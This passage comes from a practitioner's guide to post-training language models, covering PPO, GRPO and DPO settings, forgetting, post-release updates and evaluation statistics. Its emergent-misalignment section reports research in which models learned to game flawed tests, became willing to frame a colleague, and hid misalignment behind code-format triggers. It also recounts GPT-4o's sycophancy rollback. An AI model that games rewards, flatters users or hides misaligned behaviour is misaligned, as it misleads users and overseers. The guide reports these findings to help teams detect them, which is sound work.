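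There is less evidence on how often collapse happens than on how often over-optimization does. Spangher and colleagues identified their collapsed runs by comparing reward with win rate. In GRPO, collapse reinforces itself because groups of identical responses provide no signal for recovery.

A team can detect a loss of variety by sampling 16 responses to each of a few dozen prompts at every checkpoint and counting how many are meaningfully different. A larger β, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint preserves more variety but gives a smaller gain in reward. For a tool that extracts dates from invoices, preserving variety isn't worth the smaller gain.

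### Learning rate, batch size and the KL term

Xu and colleagues' tests show that PPO's results depend heavily on settings that the name "PPO" doesn't specify. They first rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size (advantage normalization), then also raised the batch size from 64 responses, and finally let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The programming columns show how often at least one of five attempts worked.

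| Version | Dialogue reward | Easy problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Also with a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO already worked on dialogue, where changes such as larger batches and advantage normalization made little difference. On code, it performed very badly until Xu and colleagues made these changes. They credit larger batches with the biggest benefit, but in these figures advantage normalization helped more at every level of difficulty.

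Batch size matters most when success is rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no successes. With 512 attempts the chance falls to 0.6%, but each update requires generating eight times as many attempts. The moving reference model also has a drawback, because it loosens the limit on how far the policy can drift over the whole run.

Good settings don't carry over well between methods or tasks. In Spangher and colleagues' search, PPO did best with a KL weight of 0.05 to 0.1, while online DPO did best with 0.3 on both tasks with a trained reward model. IPO's best learning rate was ten times higher for dialogue than for summaries. Spangher and colleagues suggest limiting either the size of each update or the distance from the SFT model, because strict limits on both may prevent learning. DPO's best runs were an exception because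 they combined the lowest learning rate with the highest KL weight.

A learning rate that is too high usually causes a sudden jump in KL divergence early on. Comparing the model's success rate on held-out prompts with its rate before training is a more important check, and would have revealed basic PPO's failure on code immediately.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can cause failures on tasks unrelated to the training data. In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing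 a bank in its suggestions. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

Training data that is only partly bad can cause misalignment. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. At 5%, behavioral tests still showed no misalignment, but a feature the researchers associate with toxic characters had already become more active. Monitoring this feature requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on them, which few product teams have.

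For a team using reinforcement learning, training is more likely to go wrong because the model can game its rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to do things like frame a colleague for a violation. Models trained without the loopholes did not become more willing to do such things. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also prevented this change, although the model still cheated.

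To prevent the problem in advance, they first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as harmless. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. This is a warning against relying on what a model says. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. Because results vary this much between runs, one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

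Fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless data can improve its results on standard tests without fully removing the misalignment. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers by fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models could still misbehave on prompts with code-like cues after training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. They also tested GPT-4o trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template.

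A single overall score can also miss the problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but shifted by 0.425 on deception. These results don't show which model to choose, because each combination of model and dataset was trained only once and the adapters may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.

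Most of these experiments used SFT on deliberately bad examples, which are very different from ordinary preference data. Domingues and colleagues' control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, barely changed. The main danger for a careful team is therefore that a labeler or grader rewards wrong answers. A preference pair can easily contain two wrong answers, with the more convincing one marked as chosen. Adjusting the training schedule is unlikely to fix this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved broad alignment while learning the narrow task equally well.

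When errors would have serious consequences, the best use of money is to have experts check the chosen answers and try to cheat the grader before training starts. The team should test for several kinds of bad behavior separately, both before and after training, and include unrelated questions written in the style and format of the training data. A hundred clean responses are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and the team needs about 3,000 clean responses to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

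### Whether DPO is the stable choice

DPO is commonly ranked as more stable than PPO, and this is generally true of running the training program. DPO has fewer parts that can fail, and its data doesn't change as the model does. PPO with untested settings can leave a model worse than it started. But DPO can also fail badly, as when it left Xu and colleagues' programming model writing meaningless fragments.

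The ranking doesn't hold for the behavior of the finished model. DPO over-optimizes, exaggerates length and can undo refusals, and this can happen even while its loss falls smoothly. PPO has problems too, but people are more likely to notice them during training, because the run keeps producing new responses to read. There is too little evidence to rank the methods on repeatability, because few of these experiments repeated the same run and none did so for both methods.

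A team with nobody to supervise a reinforcement learning run still has good reason to choose DPO. It should use some of the effort this saves to keep several checkpoints from each pass through the training data and read the outputs of each one.

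## Changing a model's behaviour after release

The checkpoints a team keeps during training are useful again after release, because a released model rarely goes long without needing changes. Users may find a fault the tests missed or make requests nobody planned for. A company may change its refund policy, or a new law may restrict what a chatbot can tell children. The developer of the base model may withdraw it or release a better one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, points out that the usual alignment pipeline makes one pass over a fixed dataset, and that rerunning the whole pipeline for every correction is impractical.

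These events leave very different amounts of time to respond. A harmful fault may need a fix within hours, while a law usually has a start date the team knows months ahead. What users want changes so gradually that a team may miss the change unless it regularly compares recent requests with its test prompts.

### Five ways to make a change

The times in the table are rough estimates for a small team that already has its tests and training scripts.

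| Route | Time to take effect | How to undo it | What it can change | Main risk to other behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt or written policy | Minutes to a day | Restore the old text | Anything the model can do when told | The new text conflicts with other instructions |
| Swap a LoRA adapter | Minutes if the adapter exists, days if not | Load the old adapter | One customer or task at a time | Side effects on every request that uses the adapter |
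| Add pairs and rerun DPO | Days to weeks, mostly for labels | Load the old weights | Requests like those in the pairs | Earlier preferences weaken |
| Revise the grader and continue training | Days to weeks | Load the old weights | Anything the grader can score | The model exploits errors in the new grader |
| Rebuild from the base model | Weeks to months | Keep the old model running | Everything | Any behavior may change |

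Undoing a change is easy only if the team has kept the complete old version, including its prompt, weights and sampling settings. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 84 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full weights, so a team that uses adapters can keep every version it has released. Conversations from the faulty version stay in the logs after the team reverts, and the fault can return if the team later trains on them.

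If the grader caused the problem, continuing to train the current model is risky because it has already learned to exploit the old grader. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the fault is safer.

When a rule changes, the team has to remove the old preference pairs before training on new ones, because training on the old pairs still reinforces the old rule. Suppose that in 900 pairs the preferred answer gives customers 30 days to return a product, and the team adds 100 pairs on the same question in which the preferred answer gives 14 days. The best fit to all 1,000 pairs gives the 14-day answer only a 10% chance of being preferred. Finding the 900 old pairs is much easier if the team recorded which version of the policy each label followed.

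### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that separated the changes' effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to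 an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

A modest change in the weighting of reward signals can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the honest reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on clicks, while the flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply totals 0.82 and the flattering one 0.74. At 40%, the honest reply totals 0.74 and the flattering one 0.78. The ranking changes when the weight on clicks passes one third, even though each reply's scores on the two signals stay the same.

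The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' response was positive. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the model had also been trained on, so a good result was weak evidence that the clicks were a sound training signal.

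OpenAI then used the fastest route first:

1. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday.
2. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm.
3. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems along the way.

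Neither the prompt change nor the rollback required any training. The prompt change gave OpenAI time but did not fully fix the problem, and the rollback was possible only because the earlier model was still available. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and that it will test for sycophancy before each release. A smaller team can run a similar test with little effort by writing a few dozen prompts in which the user is clearly wrong but wants to be told they are right.

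### Does new training erase old training?

Any method that changes a model's weights can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that online reinforcement learning causes less of it than SFT. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When two models had learned the new task equally well, the GRPO model had kept nearly all of its earlier ability, while the SFT model had often lost a good deal. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

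Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and online training finds one close to the original. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 30% of the time, correctly in wording B 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Reinforcing the correct answers among its own samples raises A and B in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. SFT on examples that all use wording B would also make the model right every time, but the divergence would be 2.30 nats. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence.

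They also found that this divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% among the language models. In the toy task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The algorithm therefore seems to affect forgetting mainly through how much divergence it causes.

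Offline preference training may not protect a model from forgetting. A model trained with SimPO on correct and incorrect answers from outside sources forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. An online method that reinforced correct answers without penalizing wrong ones did as well as GRPO. But SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so DPO, which does, might have done better.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the ranking in *Retaining by Doing* on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two of their tests for forgetting measured safety. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused forgetting, but sampling new responses at the start of each pass over the data greatly reduced it. A team can sample responses this way without building an online training system.

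Later tests suggest that the advantage of online training is less general. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to match larger teachers, and varied the learning rate separately from whether the student or the teacher generated the responses. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at five times that rate. The source of the responses had a much smaller effect.

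With one of the two losses that Piskorz and colleagues tried, the lower learning rate barely reduced accuracy on the new task. In contrast, Chen and colleagues had found that a lower rate in SFT reduced forgetting but also left the model worse at the new task. A possible reason for the difference is that the students in the distillation experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which contain far more information than a single written answer. With either method, a team that sees forgetting should try a lower learning rate before considering a different method.

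Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the new tasks are unfamiliar enough. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation, geometry and financial charts.

| Method | Average accuracy right after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
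|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost about half as much as SFT, which is still a serious loss for a product. CPO, the paper's own method, identifies the weights that changed most during each task and penalizes changes to them during later tasks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is in the wrong place. It limits how far the model moves on the new task's prompts, while forgetting depends on how far it moves on the old ones. For an old task scored between 0 and 1, they prove that:

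change in average score ≤ √( (H/2) · KL )

H is the maximum length of a response in tokens. KL is the average divergence per token between the old and new models, measured on the old model's responses to old prompts. If H is 200 and the divergence is 0.0001 nats, the score can't have fallen by more than 0.1. At 0.02 nats, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The formula is too loose to replace testing, but it and a similar bound in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) give a reason to store old prompts and responses. Scoring the stored responses with a new model takes one pass and can reveal an unexpected shift.

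The evidence that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting is also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though it had only six results for each combination of model and task.

Developers' training pipelines seem to cause less forgetting than most experiments designed to study it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models before and after a stage of training and found mostly low to moderate losses. The largest were in knowledge and culture. Merging models did not reliably prevent these losses.

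It is worth counting the questions that a model used to get right and gets wrong after an update, because average accuracy may not show them. If an update to a benefits adviser makes 50 answers in 1,000 wrong and corrects 50 others, its accuracy hasn't changed, but the people who ask the first 50 questions are worse off. A team should read the newly wrong answers before each release.

When customers fine-tune a model, they can make it less safe or less helpful, and the team releasing it can train it in advance to resist this. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats later fine-tuning as a change of limited KL divergence, and trains the model to stay safe and helpful after such a change.

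### Adding preferences to an aligned model

Most updates to a deployed assistant add preferences instead of skills. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of update in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one set of preferences and then on another. The table shows the share of held-out pairs for the first objective where the trained model favored the chosen response more strongly than the original model did. A share of 50% means training had no net effect.

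| First objective, then second | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF data) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF data) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Following instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |

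In the first row, the average margin by which the model favored the helpful response fell by 69%. In the last row, by contrast, training for honesty also made the model better at following instructions. The harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF taught such a strong preference that later training didn't weaken it. A team can therefore expect later training to weaken earlier preferences mainly when the new preferences come from a different kind of request and the old ones were only weakly learned.

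The averages combine gains and losses on individual pairs. Even in the first row, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the gradients for the second objective were nearly perpendicular to those for the first. They take this as a sign that the losses came from indirect drift rather than direct conflict between the two goals.

The experiment measured the probabilities of stored responses but did not evaluate what the models wrote. This is an important weakness in the results, because such measures have been a poor guide to quality in other studies of DPO. Each sequence was also run only once.

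Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on six preference datasets in turn, using SFT and then DPO on each. The datasets covered qualities such as helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. A language model then judged the final model's own responses on all six.

| Training | Final score |
|---|---|
| One dataset after another | 39.7 |
| One after another, mixing in stored examples from earlier datasets | 49.1 |
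| LifeAlign | 57.4 |
| All six datasets together | 57.0 |

LifeAlign multiplies DPO's loss for each pair by (1 − p)², where p is the model's predicted chance that the labeler picked the chosen response. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 90%, so training largely preserves what the model has already learned. After each dataset, the method also halves the part of the update to the model's weights that overlaps with earlier updates.

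Mixing in old examples takes much less work than LifeAlign and may be nearly as good. It scored 59.4 on Mistral 7B, compared with 60.1 for LifeAlign, and 57.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 60.8.

For a small team, the most useful comparison is between the first and last rows. Training on everything together needs no special method, and Li and colleagues include it as a strong upper bound for the others. A DPO run takes little compute, so a team that still has its old pairs can start again from its SFT model and train on the old and new pairs together, which avoids applying one update on top of another. Continuing from the current model makes more sense when privacy rules have required the team to delete its old data, or when it never had the training data for a model it downloaded.

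### What carries over to a new base model

Replacing the base model discards the trained weights but not the work that went into them.

| Method | What the team can reuse | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The policy text and test prompts | Test again, because a new model may respond differently to the same words |
| Best-of-N | The grader | Check the grader on the new model's responses |
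| DPO or KTO | The pairs or ratings, and their prompts | Sample new responses if the new model already writes better ones |
| Reinforcement learning | The prompts and the grader | Choose prompts of suitable difficulty again, and check the grader |
| Any method with a LoRA adapter | The data behind the adapter | Train a new adapter |

An adapter is useless on a different model because it consists of adjustments to particular weights. A reward model can still score the new model's text, but it may be inaccurate on responses unlike those in its training data, so the team should compare its rankings with human judgments on a few hundred new pairs of responses. Test suites and rubrics last longest because they describe the task and don't depend on any one model's style.

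However, the same rubric may give an answer a different score if a team has to replace the model that applies it. In OpenAI's example of reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader relies on one dated snapshot of GPT-4o. A team that keeps a few hundred responses with their old scores and human ratings can check a replacement grader before training with it.

Old preference pairs can be useful even when the new model writes better than the chosen responses. The Olmo 3 developers found that training a model to imitate such responses made it worse, while DPO on the same responses paired with much weaker ones still improved it. A trial run with the old pairs costs little. If it fails, the team can still reuse the prompts by having the new model answer them and a judge or labelers compare the answers.

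### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

A team that trains through a provider's service can lose the ability to make any of these updates except prompt changes. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the timetable for closing its fine-tuning platform and related tools.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new training jobs |
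| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and several older models |
| November 30, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the platform for running evaluations and of prompts stored with OpenAI |
| January 6, 2027 | No customer can start a new training job |

Other fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI's notice uses the word "deprecated", which elsewhere on the same page means only that OpenAI has announced a shutdown. According to a reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on the company's forum, the word here means the shutdown itself. The schedule supports that reading, since GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions had the same shutdown date.

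The October shutdown affected reinforcement fine-tuning most, because o4-mini was the only model OpenAI's guide listed for it. Customers had six months' notice. OpenAI recommends replacing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but the guide's December 2026 list of models for fine-tuning includes nothing newer than the GPT-4.1 family. A customer who moves can reproduce the old behavior only with prompts and other run-time methods, or by training an open model elsewhere.

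A team that steers a rented model with prompts still has to move when the provider retires that model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI also warns that behavior changes between versions, so each move requires another round of tests. Still, revising and testing a prompt may take days, which is much less work than moving a trained model to another provider or to the team's own machines.

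Open weights that the team has downloaded have no shutdown date, but the team has to run them itself or find a company that will, and decide when to retire the model. A reasonable compromise is for the team to rent the computation but keep the weights, prompts, preference pairs, graders and test results in ordinary files it controls.

### Does frequent change favor steering at run time?

Rules and facts that the model only has to read can go in the prompt, which is faster to update than the model itself. If a refund policy changed every month and a training update took two weeks, the trained model would give the old policy about half of the time. With the policy in the prompt, the error would last an hour. The prompt also makes it easy to see which rule was in force when a customer complained.

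The argument is much weaker when the problem is a habit. In the tests of advice on Qwen3-8B, the best training method reduced the model's tendency to side with the user far more than the best prompt did. OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o helped, but the company still replaced the weights. Training is also the better choice when conveying the desired behavior takes more examples than a prompt can hold, or when a long prompt would make every reply too slow or expensive. For rules that users try to break and a program can't check, such as when to refuse, training gives the model a tendency that doesn't depend on one paragraph of instructions.

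A company's views on honesty or dangerous requests usually change far less often than its prices. A team can therefore train the model on those views and put details like prices in the prompt, which also reduces the risk of forgetting because the model needs fewer training runs.

The training data must not fix a policy that the prompt is meant to set. If every preference pair mentions a 30-day refund, the model may keep offering 30 days after the prompt changes to 14. To prevent this, the team can include the policy in each pair's prompt and vary it. The same question then appears with 14, 30 and 60 days, and the chosen response always follows the policy shown. The model learns to use the policy in the prompt, so the team can change it later by editing only the prompt.

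## A procedure for choosing a method

Several guides condense these trade-offs into a table or a short list of questions that leads to a method. These guides are quick to use and cover some of the right criteria, but a team that relies on one alone can easily pick a method that doesn't address its problem.

### What decision tables get right and wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has one of the fullest procedures for choosing a method, with ten questions. It recommends GRPO when a program can verify the rewards, and PPO when a team needs the highest quality on complex tasks. For preference pairs it recommends DPO, or IPO if the pairs are noisy, and for ratings of single responses it recommends KTO. The questions about feedback and memory are the most useful, because a team can answer them in an afternoon and the answers rule methods out.

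The guide also grades each method's stability in a word or two, which is much less useful.

| Method | Stability grade | What the grade leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Low | After tuning, it did best in Xu and colleagues' programming tests |
| GRPO | Medium | At 1.5 billion parameters, one version scored 58% in Li's tests and another 5% |
| DPO | High | It more than halved one model's refusals of harmful requests in Razin and colleagues' tests |
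| IPO | Very high | Its best learning rate was ten times higher for dialogue than for summaries |
| Best-of-N | Perfect | A larger N gives the grader's errors more influence |

The grades apply to only one meaning of "stable", that a run finishes without trouble. Each grade also applies to a named method, whose settings can vary widely. CISPO, the GRPO variant that collapsed in Li's tests, is the one *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends as the default for large-scale reinforcement learning. Li clipped probability ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, which affected 73% to 85% of them, whereas the guide's example allows much larger increases. Li's settings may therefore have caused the collapse.

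The order of the questions matters too. The first one directs every team with checkable answers to GRPO, even though a later chapter of the same guide warns that reinforcement learning will probably fail if the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. Almost any team would say it needs the highest quality. None of the ten questions covers whether a better prompt would be enough.

Guides also contradict one another. For a team with good preference pairs and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would recommend DPO, Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most teams, and Li recommends SFT for models this small. SimPO came last in Li's tests at that size, but Li used settings far from those SimPO's developers advise, so the tests don't show which recommendation is right.

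Any such table also goes out of date. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, a post about the company's widely used training library, calls post-training a field that "keeps invalidating its own assumptions". Two of the ten questions in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* already lead to models released in September 2026.

### The steps

A procedure ages more slowly than a table because it relies on the team's own measurements:

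1. Describe the desired behavior and build a held-out test from real requests.
2. Rule out the methods that the team's weights, feedback, hardware or legal duties don't allow.
3. Try the cheapest method that remains.
4. If the result falls short, find out why.
5. Add another method only if it addresses that cause.
6. Compare the new version with the old one on equal budgets.
7. Check what else has changed.
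8. Before release, settle how to update the model and how to go back.

OpenAI's workflow also starts with the test, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether a change helped. The team should set its targets before it sees any results. It might require that people prefer the new version at least 60% of the time and that at most 1% of replies invent a refund term.

Some of the test prompts are worth reserving for the final decision. If a team compares five new versions with the current model on 200 prompts each, and none is really better, the luckiest version will still appear to win about 54% of the time. Retesting it on the reserved prompts removes that advantage.

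Some constraints are harder or easier to get around than they look. A company that never used OpenAI's fine-tuning service can't start now at any price. But a team with one small GPU can rent a larger one for a weekend, so the small GPU should rule out a method only if the rental would cost more than the method is worth.

Prompting is usually the cheapest remaining method. If that isn't enough and the team has good examples for the model to imitate, SFT is normally next. According to a sample chapter on post-training from No Starch Press, SFT is often sufficient, and going straight to reinforcement learning is bound to waste GPU time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which began reinforcement learning from the base model, is an exception to the second claim, but few product teams have DeepSeek's resources.

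### Finding the cause of a shortfall

*SFT, RLHF, and DPO* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that teams should ask what kind of gap they are trying to close instead of spending weeks debating methods. A simple way to find out is to sample 16 responses to each of 50 prompts on which the model failed and have someone who knows the task read them.

| Cause | Typical sign | What may help | What probably won't |
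|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Hardly any of the 16 responses is good, even with a careful prompt and examples | SFT on demonstrations, further pretraining, a better base model | DPO or reinforcement learning |
| Wrong preference | Some responses are good, but the model usually gives a worse one | DPO, KTO, reinforcement learning, best-of-N | More general training text |
| Poor coverage | Failures cluster in kinds of request missing from the training data | Data from those requests | Another algorithm on the same data |
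| Weak grader | The grader's scores rise, but people don't prefer the responses | Better labels, a stronger judge, a revised rubric | More training against the same grader |

The counts also show how much a method could achieve. If 30 of the 50 failed prompts have a good response among the 16, training the model to favor its better responses could fix at most about 60% of the failures, and the other 20 prompts need a different approach.

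*The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of training its open model SmolLM3, has clear examples of two of these causes. SmolLM3 could switch its reasoning mode on in the first turn of a conversation but failed badly in later turns, because its reasoning data contained only single-turn examples. The developers kept the same training method and fixed the problem by adding multi-turn conversations.

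The model did poorly at hard math and programming because it lacked the skill. The developers continued pretraining it on reasoning examples before running SFT again, and its scores on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench nearly tripled. They advise against this extra stage when the base model already has the skill, or when the goal is something shallow like conversational style.

OpenAI's guidance on when not to use each method fits the same pattern. OpenAI advises against using SFT to add entirely new knowledge and suggests retrieval instead, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. It also advises against DPO for completely new tasks and against reinforcement fine-tuning when the model has no initial skill.

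### How many test prompts a comparison needs

Once the team has a second version, it needs enough prompts to tell real improvement from luck. Let p be the true win rate of the new version over the old. The number of prompts is approximately:

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a true win rate of 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 prompts. Halving the gap from 50% roughly quadruples the number, so a win rate of 55% requires about 780.

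That assumes a judge who always identifies the response users would prefer. If the judge is right with probability q and its mistakes are random, the win rate it reports is:

observed win rate = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(p − 0.5)

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, as it would have in Spangher and colleagues' comparison. Putting 0.54 into the first formula gives about 1,220 prompts.

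| True win rate | Judge always right | Judge right 85% of the time | Judge right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 98 | 305 |
| 65% | 85 | 176 | 545 |
| 60% | 194 | 400 | 1,220 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,600 | 4,900 |

A published calculation gives almost the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether models favor their own medical answers, needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28, the value for 90% power, gives 113.

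Small test sets are common in tutorials. OpenAI's demonstration of DPO sets aside 50 of its 500 pairs for testing. That is enough to show how the software works, but with 50 prompts, an evaluator could reliably detect a win rate only if it were about 70% or more. Sampling ten responses to each of 20 prompts doesn't solve this, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

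For tasks with pass-or-fail results, both versions should attempt the same tasks. Suppose the new version solves 64% and the old one 60%. Confirming the difference would take about 2,300 tasks per version if each got its own random set. When both attempt the same tasks, only those where the results differ matter. If the new version solves 9% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 5% that the old one solves, about 670 tasks are enough.

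### Judges that err in one direction

Testing on more prompts averages out an LLM judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of responses with known correct preferences. On one subset, the judge chose the correct response 58% of the time, and correcting for response length and format raised this to 86%. A team testing a version that writes longer answers could therefore measure a large, statistically significant improvement that isn't real.

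*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparing two versions is less reliable than scoring one, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from either. If it also accepts 20% of one model's wrong answers and 40% of the other's, perhaps because the second model sounds more confident, their scores will be 69% and 75%.

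The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same responses and use their labels to correct the judge's totals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this on six models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for every model, and such biases can put models in the wrong order. Correcting the win rates with human votes on 10% of the data reduced the bias for all six.

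The corrected result is less precise than the number of judgments suggests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example comparing four conditions with no true difference between them. Uncorrected judge scores led to a false finding every time. Correction reduced the rate to 3.7%, the same as with human ratings alone. Adding the judge's scores made 30 human ratings per condition as informative as 47. With a similar judge, a team that would otherwise need 194 human comparisons might still need about 120.

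### Equal budgets and side effects

A new method often beats the baseline because it was tuned more. Both methods should get the same labels, the same number of tuning runs, and similar compute. Hugging Face points out that post-training runs are short enough to test a full range of learning rates, so this is usually feasible.

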